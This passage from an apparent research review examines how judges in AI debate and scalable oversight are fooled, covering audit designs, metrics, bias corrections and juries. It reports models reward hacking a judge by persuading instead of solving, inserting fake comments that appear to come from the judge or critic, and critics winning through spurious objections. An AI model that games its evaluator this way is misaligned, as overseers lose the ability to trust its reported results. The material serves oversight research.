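MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are uninformative scores 0. For the hypothetical judge who is weak on skipped steps, the coefficient falls from 0.24 at the start to about zero at s = 6, although the judge hasn't changed. Kenton and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking. Either kind of error can lower the coefficient, so a fall doesn't show whether the judge is accepting too many wrong solutions or rejecting too many correct ones.

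Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the coefficient fell, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. The model learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem. One trick it used for this appeared in about 90% of its solutions before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the coefficient held steady for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

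| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts, no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdicts, with a critic | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's verdicts and the true answers. The two-point gain is small and less certain than the statistics imply, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It matters more that the accuracy lasted, because on tasks without known answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

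Two side experiments help explain why a model gains so much from exploiting a judge's weak spots. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's mistakes may be much the same from one question to the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. They also had the judge pick the better of two solutions. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster, so forcing a choice does not protect the judge when nobody argues against either solution.

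#### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem. The judge favoured length, so its errors moved from accepting wrong solutions to rejecting correct ones. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. A proposer that loses no matter what it writes gets no useful signal about which solutions are right.

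The easiest false claim to defend became "there is an error". The proposed explanation is that the critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Even with a limit, it mixed real objections with emphatic demands and quibbles about wording. It did this whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to attack them, because it received more reward for attacking.

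Kenton and colleagues note that a critic with few words may be unable to explain a subtle error. A word limit that stops false claims of error could therefore make it easier to defend false claims of correctness that take a long explanation to refute.

The balance also depends on the judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, and the judge often believed it. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level the normal judge reached without a reply.

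In another test, the critic trained on true labels. It learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict.

The effect of the critic's own training is less clear. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that untrained critics could help sufficiently capable judges, but in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic.

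#### Rising accuracy with a worsening judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which the proposer became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both experiments used mathematics problems and a weaker judge. But the other team's judge was already good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had almost mastered its easier problem set before training. Kenton and colleagues think the team therefore limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word-pieces) to leave room for improvement. Some of the model's later gain may just reflect learning to work within that limit.

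Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse because training compares a proposer's attempts at the same problem. Suppose a harsh critic lowers the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 65% to 35% and of wrong ones from 40% to 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts them at a rate 25 points higher than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to produce correct solutions. If the critic can get correct and wrong solutions rejected equally often, that difference disappears and the proposer no longer learns to favor correct ones. This would explain why accuracy held up despite the critic's tricks in one experiment and collapsed in the unlimited runs of the other, though neither team tested the explanation directly.

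A judge that has become too harsh may be tolerable to someone who needs only good solutions, but it is a serious problem for anyone who also wants to rely on its verdicts.

### Which wrong answers got through

These experiments show that training exploits a judge's errors, but they provide little evidence about which false conclusions judges find hardest to reject. Egashira and colleagues chose the weak classes themselves. Zhou counted wrong answers without sorting them by type of mistake. Kenton and colleagues sorted the model's tactics rather than its wrong answers, and write that they don't fully understand which kinds of reward hacking are prevented by debate.

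Wang came closest by having a language model label the first error in each of 220 supposedly wrong answers that the judges had accepted, 20 from each of 11 pairings.

| First error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, such as a missing step or the wrong operation | 127 |
| Arithmetic slip | 54 |
| Misread number or relation | 28 |
| No error, or a disputable official answer | 9 |
| Other | 2 |

In one accepted answer, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, explaining every step, but then added the numbers up to 31 instead of 41. Most of the accepted answers Wang examined were similarly fluent and confident, with an ordinary mistake somewhere and no obvious tricks.

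Wrong plans make up 58% of the accepted answers, but they aren't necessarily the easiest mistake to defend. As with the mistaken debates in the story experiments, nobody sorted the cases the judges got right, so we can't calculate error rates from these shares.

Better judges did not clearly change the mix of errors. Arithmetic slips accounted for 10 of the 40 answers that fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, 12 of 40 for the middle one and 9 of 40 for the largest. Wang also had a Llama judge read wrong answers that had fooled these three. It accepted about half of the models' wrong answers even before training. Compared with that rate, it was somewhat more likely to accept answers that had fooled the larger two Qwen2.5 judges, but hardly more likely, and in one case less likely, to accept those that had fooled the smallest. What made answers convincing to the smallest judge was therefore at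 least partly specific to that judge.

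## How to measure answer-dependent bias

A list of a judge's mistakes can't show which false answers are easiest to defend, because it leaves out similar answers that the judge judged correctly. Researchers need an experiment designed to measure the error rate for each kind of answer.

### An audit in five steps

1. Define the answer classes, and assign every answer to one, before anyone sees a verdict.
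2. Have debaters defend every answer to every question, including answers that look hopeless.
3. Run each debate again with the speaking order reversed, then run both versions with the debaters on opposite sides.
4. Ask the judge how likely each answer is, both before and after the arguments.
5. Report the errors for each class separately, with a margin of error that treats questions, not verdicts, as the independent units.

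A question with two answers therefore needs four debates. Each person should judge only one of them, because anyone who has already heard the case will remember it. A model judge can start fresh each time. Without the reversal in step 3, the audit could have the same problem as the detective experiment, where nobody could separate the effect of speaking order from the differences between stories.

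The experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* followed most of this design, and they show why step 4 matters. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged consultancies, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among the copies instructed to hold the true general belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those instructed to hold the false one. Consultancy had weakened both beliefs, but the two changes partly offset each other, so overall accuracy only fell from 51.5% to 48%.

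Including a comparison whose result is known in advance also helps. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be a false alarm. An auditor of judges could split one answer class in half at random and check that no gap appears. Adding a judge with a deliberately planted bias would test whether the audit can find a real gap.

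### Three invented judges

Suppose three judges each review 1,000 answers about whether a program has a bug. Of these, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Among the wrong ones, 20 say a faulty program has no bug, and 180 report a bug that isn't there.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Patchy judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 800) | 760 | 560 | 560 |
| False "no bug" accepted (of 20) | 12 | 2 | 20 |
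| False "bug" accepted (of 180) | 108 | 18 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 74% | 74% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.696 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| d' | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| c | −0.95 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The lenient judge ranks first on accuracy only because most of the answers are right. A judge that accepted every answer would score 80% and also beat the strict judge. Macro-F1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

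Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it rejects, so it doesn't depend on how many answers of each kind there are. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing a judge that will compare AI systems. If H is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and F the false acceptance rate, then

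apparent gap between two systems = (H − F) × true gap

Balanced accuracy is (H − F + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks judges by how much of the true difference in accuracy between two systems shows up in their acceptance rates. If one system is right 10 percentage points more often than another, its acceptance rate will be 6 points higher with the strict judge and 3.5 points higher with the lenient one. In a simulation of 100,000 choices among three judges, Collot and colleagues picked the best judge 75.2% of the time with balanced accuracy and 67.5% of the time with ordinary accuracy.

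Balanced accuracy does not show which way a judge leans. The hypothetical Judges A and B from the beginning both score 75% on it, although B accepts nearly twice as many wrong answers. Of the six metrics, only c shows the lean directly.

The Matthews coefficient depends less than accuracy does on the mix of right and wrong answers, which is one reason Kenton and colleagues chose it, but the mix still affects it. If 98% of the answers were right instead of 80%, the lenient judge's coefficient would drop from 0.43 to 0.21 with no change in the judge. Plotting H and F as well is safer during training, when the share of right answers keeps changing.

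None of the six metrics distinguishes the strict judge from the patchy one, which accepts every false "no bug" answer. That bias can reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and all its errors are false "no bug" answers, while another is right 90% of the time and all its errors are false "bug" answers. The patchy judge accepts 76% of the first system's answers and 63% of the second's, so the worse system looks 13 points better. The formula above fails here because it assumes, as the simulation did, that F is the same for both systems.

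The remedy is to calculate the metrics within each class, using both true and false answers. For "no bug" answers, a low d' would then mean poor discrimination, and a low c would mean leniency. (When a judge accepts every answer in a group, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half an acceptance and half a rejection to the counts first.)

Cai and colleagues warn against measuring an argument's effect by the share of correct rejections that it overturned. That share is 50% whether a judge rejected 80 wrong answers and then accepted 40 of them, or rejected 4 and then accepted 2.

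### Separating bias from difficulty

Suppose a judge is right on 75% of the questions whose true answer is "yes" and 60% of those whose true answer is "no". A regression can estimate how much of the gap is bias and how much is difficulty:

log-odds that the judge is right = baseline + class + question + judge + (judge × class)

The class term is the difference between classes, the question term is the difficulty of each question, and the judge term is each judge's general ability. The last term allows for judges who are weak on particular classes. Here the odds of a right verdict are 3 to 1 for "yes" and 1.5 to 1 for "no", so the class term would be log 2, or about 0.69, if difficulty played no part.

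The regression can separate class from difficulty only if the same question appears in both classes. One way to arrange this is to ask of each proof both whether it is valid and whether it contains an error, as suggested earlier. If the class term stays near 0.69, the judge favours "yes". If it shrinks to zero and the question terms differ instead, some proofs are harder than others. For classes that don't allow such a rewording, the judge's accuracy before hearing any arguments can serve as a rough measure of difficulty, though the bias may already have affected it.

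Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose regressions of this kind for automatic graders and demonstrate them on simulated scores, with four questions that two models each answered 25 times. Some questions consistently received higher scores, but the terms for each combination of grader and question were close to zero. The questions therefore differed in difficulty, and no grader was unusually harsh or lenient on any one of them. The graders still disagreed a great deal, but most of the disagreement disappeared once Dubois and colleagues subtracted each grader's average leniency, so most of it was systematic.

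The method is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each term. It can also pull estimates for graders with few verdicts towards the average of their group, which helps when each judge has seen only a handful of debates.

### How many judgments an audit needs

For two classes with true accuracies p₁ and p₂ and an average of p̄, the usual formula for the number of judgments in each class is

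n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an audit of two equal classes would wrongly report a gap one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four audits in five would detect the gap if there is one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, has a calculator based on this kind of approximation.

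Telling 75% from 60% takes about 152 independent judgments per class, while telling 75% from 70% takes about 1,250. For a comparison of false acceptance rates, these numbers count only wrong answers, and the correct answers are additional.

Judgments are not independent if several judges see the same question. If ten judges see each question and their verdicts on it have a correlation of 0.2, an audit needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many judgments, or about 426 per class. At that correlation, it also needs at least 31 questions per class, however many people judge them. Khan and colleagues' human experiment had 47 questions in all, so it could not reliably have found a 15-point gap between two classes of equal size.

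Ignoring this makes results look much more certain than they are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the margins of error for three tests that contain groups of related questions. On a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin was three times the one calculated without accounting for the groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a 95% confidence interval based on it would contain the true value only about two thirds of the time.

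If the same proofs appear under both wordings, the auditor can pair the results, comparing each proof's scores under the two wordings so that differences in difficulty between proofs cancel out. Miller gives an idealised example in which the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5 and pairing reduces the variance by a third.

### Finding questions with known answers

An audit of answer-dependent bias requires someone to know which answers are right, and this is hardest on the questions where oversight matters most. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the limits of human supervision, assumes only that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, which is not enough for an audit.

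Exam questions and hidden stories come with answers. An auditor can also plant a flaw in a sound solution, which provides both a known answer and a matched pair. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of correct and flawed long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and marked or described the errors. Some errors are natural mistakes by language models. Others were planted, either by experts or by models whose changes experts then reviewed.

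The science set has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions, enough to detect a 15-point difference between the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The mathematics set has 95 of each, which is too small to detect a difference of that size on its own. Neither set is large enough to compare several kinds of flaw.

The datasets also test whether a judge can identify the error, since a judge may reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some newer models at spotting flawed solutions but worse at identifying what was wrong with them. The hardest task used arguments that correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Human experts also agreed with each other less on this task, so some of the answers counted as misses may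 be reasonable differences of opinion.

Expert labels are never perfect, and a few wrong ones can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and 5% of the labels are wrong in each direction. The set then contains 230 answers labelled "wrong", of which 40 are actually right. A perfect judge accepts those 40, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 17% and its false rejection rate only 1.3%. A 5% error rate is realistic. When four people checked a sample of 59 questions from Cai and colleagues' benchmark, a majority agreed with the reference answer on 93%. Before concluding that a judge is lenient, an auditor should therefore have experts recheck the "wrong" answers it accepted and a sample of those it rejected.

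Signal detection theory could also describe a single debate in more detail. The judge would rate each subclaim as true or false and state its confidence in each rating. The ratings yield a d' for subclaims, and a related measure, meta-d', describes how well the judge's confidence separates its right ratings from its wrong ones. A judge with a high d' and a low meta-d' can recognise false subclaims but doesn't know when to trust its own ratings. The two measures would help locate the step at which a false answer gets past the judge. The method still needs known answers, because somebody has to label every subclaim.

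### Questions that trained debaters choose

An audit on ordinary questions can miss a weakness that debaters will find. Suppose a judge always errs on one kind of question, which makes up one in a thousand questions. An audit of 300 random questions has a 74% chance of containing none of that kind. Yet trained debaters might steer a large share of their debates toward it, a risk identified in the theory of debate.

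Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes the questions people normally receive (the natural distribution) from the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge (the induced distribution). He points out that a low error rate on the natural distribution does not guarantee safety on the induced one. But the induced distribution is easy to observe, because an auditor can train the debaters, record the questions where their debates end, and draw the audit questions from those.

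The debaters should not argue about questions they trained on, because their arguments may fit those questions unusually well. *Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), a study of scam detection in videos, solves a similar problem by splitting the training videos in half. A debater trained on one half produces the debates for the other, and vice versa. Auditors could split their questions the same way. They should also repeat the audit during training, because in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the unchanged judge's Matthews coefficient kept falling as the model learned to persuade it.

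Questions from trained debates are harder to label than exam questions. A commenter on Irving's post asked how to verify a limit on human error by experiment when many of the relevant questions have no known answers. One suggestion was to spend far more on labeling a sample of questions, using teams of experts with plenty of time. This gives better labels where the judge's mistakes come from haste or lack of knowledge, but probably not where the experts share the judge's bias.

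Planted flaws have the same limitation. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they planted may differ from those of deceptive models or models that learned to debate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training for human approval concentrates a system's remaining mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Planted flaws therefore probably make judges look better than they are, and a false acceptance rate measured with them is best treated as an underestimate.

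### Classes that nobody listed

The first step of the audit covers only weaknesses that somebody has already thought of. To find others, an auditor can collect many false answers to questions with known answers, have debaters defend them all, and look for features shared by the answers that win most often. Part of this search can be automated. *Beyond Risk Cues* uses a model to score candidate debates by how strongly they push it toward the wrong label, then trains its debater on a top-scoring one.

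Another way is to read the wrong answers that a judge rewarded most. Kenton and colleagues did this, partly with automated help, for the model that trained without a critic. The model had learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. An auditor could add "the problem is flawed" to the list of classes because it is a false conclusion, but the fake comments are part of the delivery and could accompany any answer.

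A search like this will nearly always find an apparent weakness, even if none exists. Suppose 50 false answers are all equally easy to defend, and judges accept each one 30% of the time. If ten judges see each answer, there is a 91% chance that at least one answer convinces six or more of them. Someone who reads only the most successful answers will probably see a pattern in them.

Cai and colleagues' ranking of 41 persuasion techniques shows how unreliable such a list can be. When the model writing the explanations could see the image, threats reduced the rejection of wrong answers the most, by 15.2 points, and positive emotional appeals the least, by 9.1 points. But the rankings differed widely between judges, with an agreement score of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. A typical judge's ranking also changed when the writer could not see the image, with a correlation of only 0.24 between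 the two conditions. Positive emotional appeals came last in both, so the order may not be pure chance, but this evidence doesn't show that threats are the most dangerous technique.

If an auditor tests 40 classes at the 5% level and there are no real differences, they should expect two false findings. Holm's method, one of the standard corrections for testing many classes at once, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.00125, the next below 0.05 ÷ 39, and so on until one fails. The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, and *evalci* applies it to all of them by default, not just the ones a user might want to report.

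A correction doesn't help if the auditor invented the class after reading the results, because nobody can count the other patterns that would have seemed equally convincing. The auditor then needs to test the class in a second audit with new questions and new verdicts, and the sample size above applies only to that audit. The auditor should report the effect found in the second audit, which will usually be smaller because the original search selected answers whose results were partly due to chance.

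## How to correct answer-dependent bias

Once an audit has measured a judge's error rates, the simplest correction is to work out how far to trust each verdict. Let π be the share of answers that are correct before anyone judges them. As before, H is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and F is the false acceptance rate. Then

probability that an accepted answer is correct = πH ÷ [πH + (1 − π)F]

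Judge B, the lenient judge introduced earlier, accepts 95% of correct answers and 45% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, 68% of those it accepts are correct. If only a fifth are correct, that figure drops to 35%, even though the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers are the same.

The calculation is easier in odds. An acceptance by Judge B multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.95 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.1, while a rejection divides them by 11. Its rejections are therefore much stronger evidence than its acceptances. For the balanced Judge A, both verdicts change the odds by a factor of three.

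If a judge's error rate depends on the true answer, accuracy needs to be calculated separately for each answer. For example, a judge might get 90% of debates right when the true answer is "yes" and 60% when it is "no". If the true answers are evenly split, the judge's "yes" verdicts are right 69% of the time and its "no" verdicts 86%. If only a fifth of the true answers are "yes", a "yes" verdict is right 36% of the time. The judge's overall accuracy is then 66%, lower than the 80% it would get by always answering "no".

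### Estimating how many answers are correct

These calculations need π, which is usually unknown for hard questions. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Rogan and Gladen published a solution in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. The share of answers that the judge accepts, p, includes both correct and wrong ones:

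p = πH + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

π = (p − F) ÷ (H − F)

If Judge B accepts 70% of a system's answers, the estimated share of the system's answers that are correct is (0.70 − 0.45) ÷ (0.95 − 0.45), or 50%.

H and F have to come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled as correct or wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the result and a way to narrow it through the choice of calibration answers. The interval can be wide. If Judge B reviews 1,000 new answers and its error rates come from 100 correct and 100 wrong calibration answers, the 95% interval around the estimate of 50% runs from about 38% to 62%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

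The correction works best with a judge that makes few mistakes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly called 3.2% of the others similar. If it called 10% of new pairs similar, the corrected share would be about 8%. If it called fewer than 3.2% similar, the formula would give a negative number, which the researchers replace with zero.

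If the judge is poor, H − F is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the correction unstable. When GPT-4-Turbo judged Khan and colleagues' consultancies, H − F was only 8 percentage points, so a one-point error in p would move the estimate by 12.5 points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists the same formula and requires H to be greater than F.

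An alternative called PPI++ avoids the division. It starts from the share of correct answers in a labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled answers and on the sample. If the judge's verdicts carry no information about correctness, the best fraction is zero and the estimate relies on the labels alone. However, each new system needs its own labels, whereas Rogan-Gladen can reuse one calibration set for many systems if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

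#### What the formula can't repair

The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects an average. When Judge B accepts 700 of 1,000 answers, it can be used to estimate that about 225 of them are wrong, but not to identify which ones.

Training on corrected scores doesn't help either, because the correction rescales all rewards in the same way and leaves their order unchanged. The hypothetical judge described earlier accepts 65% of correct answers, 40% of wrong answers overall, and 70% of wrong answers that skip a step. Applying the formula to each verdict turns an acceptance into a reward of 2.4 and a rejection into −1.6. Correct answers then earn 1.0 on average and wrong answers earn zero, but wrong answers that skip a step earn 1.2, so the system still learns to skip steps.

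Training then makes the original error rates obsolete. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 68% of answers after 20 units of training, when 42% were correct. With the error rates measured at the start, the formula gives (0.68 − 0.40) ÷ 0.25, or 112% correct. This impossible result reveals the problem, but a smaller shift would produce a believable number that was also wrong. New labels would update F, but F would now be so close to H that tiny measurement errors would cause large errors in the estimate.

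Human error rates can also change while the system stays the same. AISI points out that auditors may find it hard to stay attentive when almost all the work they see is acceptable, so a judge might miss a larger share of errors as errors become rare.

### Thresholds and burdens of proof

If a judge reports the probability that each answer is correct, overseers can accept only answers above a cut-off. When a false acceptance does four times as much harm as a false rejection, the best cut-off is 80%, provided the probabilities are accurate. Overseers can set a higher cut-off for a class of answers whose probabilities the judge overestimates.

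A higher cut-off doesn't improve the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows what overseers would have to give up to get a false acceptance rate of 10% in every class, assuming bell curves of equal width and equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Judge's d' on the class | Correct answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 (like Judge B) | 69% | 87% |
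| 1.35 (like Judge A) | 53% | 84% |
| 0.20 (like people detecting lies) | 14% | 58% |

If the judge accepts false answers at the same rate in every class, it therefore rejects correct answers at very different rates. In the last row, it rejects 86% of the correct answers, and 42% of the answers it accepts are still wrong. Correct answers in classes like this are hard to defend and most need fair consideration, but a strict threshold rejects most of them.

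Tightening the standard for one class of answers can also push a system in training towards a different falsehood. Suppose the judge accepts 14% of true claims that a program has no bug, as in the last row, and 25% of false reports of a bug. When a program has no bug, the system is then rewarded more often for inventing one than for answering honestly. Overseers who tighten the standard for one class need to check what the system could say instead.

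Telling a model to be strict is an unreliable way to move its threshold. *SLMJury* gave its best small judges six roles, including a strict and a lenient one, and their accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. These judges had the official answer in front of them, which left little room for leniency, and accuracy can stay stable while the two error rates change in opposite directions. But the strictness instruction that Cai and colleagues tested also had only a modest average effect. Choosing the threshold from labelled examples is safer.

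#### Claims that rest on a narrow margin

A burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Debate protocols have one even if nobody chose it. "Accept unless the critic names a flaw" puts the burden on the critic, and "reject unless the proposer answers every doubt" puts it on the proposer.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* puts part of the burden on Alice, who makes the claim. She divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then dispute a subclaim or show that her conclusion would change if just a few subclaims were wrong, in which case she loses at once.

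Suppose a claim counts as true when most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, Bob can expose a false conclusion by checking a few at random. If she says that only 50 do, one bad paper would overturn the claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can instead object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers are sound.

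The paper defends this on the grounds that an argument made of many fuzzy human judgements deserves suspicion if a single mistake could reverse it. That seems reasonable, but it works against true claims that hold by a narrow margin. The opposite claim, that there is no majority, would also fail, because it too depends on every paper. Since neither side can win by making its claim, the outcome depends on what the overseers do when nobody has proved anything. If they treat an unproved claim of danger as false, they have chosen to risk missing a real danger rather than raising a false alarm.

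### Juries

A majority vote of several judges reduces independent errors, as calculated earlier for single questions. Its effect is less obvious when judges make ordinary mistakes on most questions and share a weakness on a few.

In a hypothetical jury of nine, each judge is wrong 10% of the time on ordinary questions and 80% of the time on misleading ones, which make up 10% of all questions. Each judge is 83% accurate overall, and their majority vote is 90% accurate. The majority is almost never wrong on ordinary questions, but it is wrong 98% of the time on misleading ones. A debater who can choose the question would therefore find the jury easier to exploit than any single judge.

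The remedy is to change the jury's members so that fewer share the weakness. If only three of the nine shared it, and the other six were still wrong 10% of the time on these questions, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time.

Shared weaknesses show up in the votes as correlation. The adjustment that audits need for correlated verdicts also gives the number of independent votes that a jury is worth:

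effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. For the nine judges with the shared weakness, φ is about 0.31, so they are worth about 2.6 effective votes. As the jury grows, the number of effective votes approaches but never exceeds 1 ÷ φ.

#### Nine models

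*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI they chose between two hypotheses, and on RewardBench between two responses to a prompt. For MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

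| Task | Effective votes | Jury's accuracy | Best single judge | Accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.3 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury of nine models was about as informative as two independent votes. In three of the four tasks the best single judge beat the jury, though finding out which judge is best requires known answers. Unanimity among models is much weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same errors. When all nine agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

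The shared errors also leaned towards one answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and 51% of their wrong answers to those questions were "contradiction", compared with only 16.5% of the correct answers. This answer-dependent bias persisted across models from different developers, even though using different developers is the usual way to diversify a jury.

Some of these errors may just be disagreements about what counts as a contradiction, because Kohli included many questions on which the annotators were divided. But that can't explain all of them, because the jury was still worth only 2.7 votes on questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

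Other ways of combining the votes barely improved accuracy. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the jury's MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the score to 69.2%. Models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. *SLMJury* also found that once single judges had reached about 89% accuracy, juries of three small models were only 0.06 points more accurate.

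Averaging helps where the errors are mostly noise. In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Pfau reports a test of ways to use extra samples from a critic. Averaging the judge's scores over several critics had a large effect, while picking the strongest critic added little except in one coding setting. Pfau also argues that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that research automated with one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection.

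#### Human juries

People's errors overlap less than AI models' do. Kohli estimates that ten annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But people can still share a bias. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, voting after the debates did not help groups in which most members had started with a false belief.

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) argues that this kind of weakness deserves far more study. Human judgements enter at every stage of alignment, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, but researchers have rarely examined how people form them. The paper lists five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and a lack of the expertise needed to check an answer.

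Adding jurors helps with limited attention because they can divide the work, but it doesn't give a group expertise that none of its members has. Where people hold different values, a vote only shows which side is larger. Many biases also affect most people in the same direction. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris and others, gives the example of anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their estimates towards it. If all the jurors read the same misleading number, their average will be misleading too. The proposal leaves open how to correct for such distortions.

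Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a person can check a single AI system's work without an opposing debater, provided the result would not change if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. They suggest using redundancy to make tasks robust in this way, by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. Redundancy corrects stray mistakes, but it doesn't help if every wording misleads everyone.

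The example of a long contract shows another limit. The contract is acceptable only if every clause is, so one wrong judgement can change the result. Even if five people check each clause and the majority decides, a bad contract can be approved if three of them make the same mistake about a single clause.

### Letting the attacker overrule the judge

Juries try to remove the judge's systematic errors. Irving proposed in 2025 to leave those errors in place and require arguments to hold up despite them. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In his proposal, Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob disputes it.

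1. The overseers choose a distribution of questions and a limit ε, such as 1%.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks the questions on which he may overrule the judge. It may mark at most a share ε of the distribution.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual, putting small questions to the judge.
4. If a question is marked, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. Otherwise the judge's answer stands.
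5. Alice wins only if her claim holds up under the resulting answers.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may mark up to ten. The judge is wrong about eight of the 1,000, and Alice defends a false claim that depends on one of those eight. In ordinary debate she could steer towards that question and win. Here Bob marks all eight and supplies the right answers, so her argument fails.

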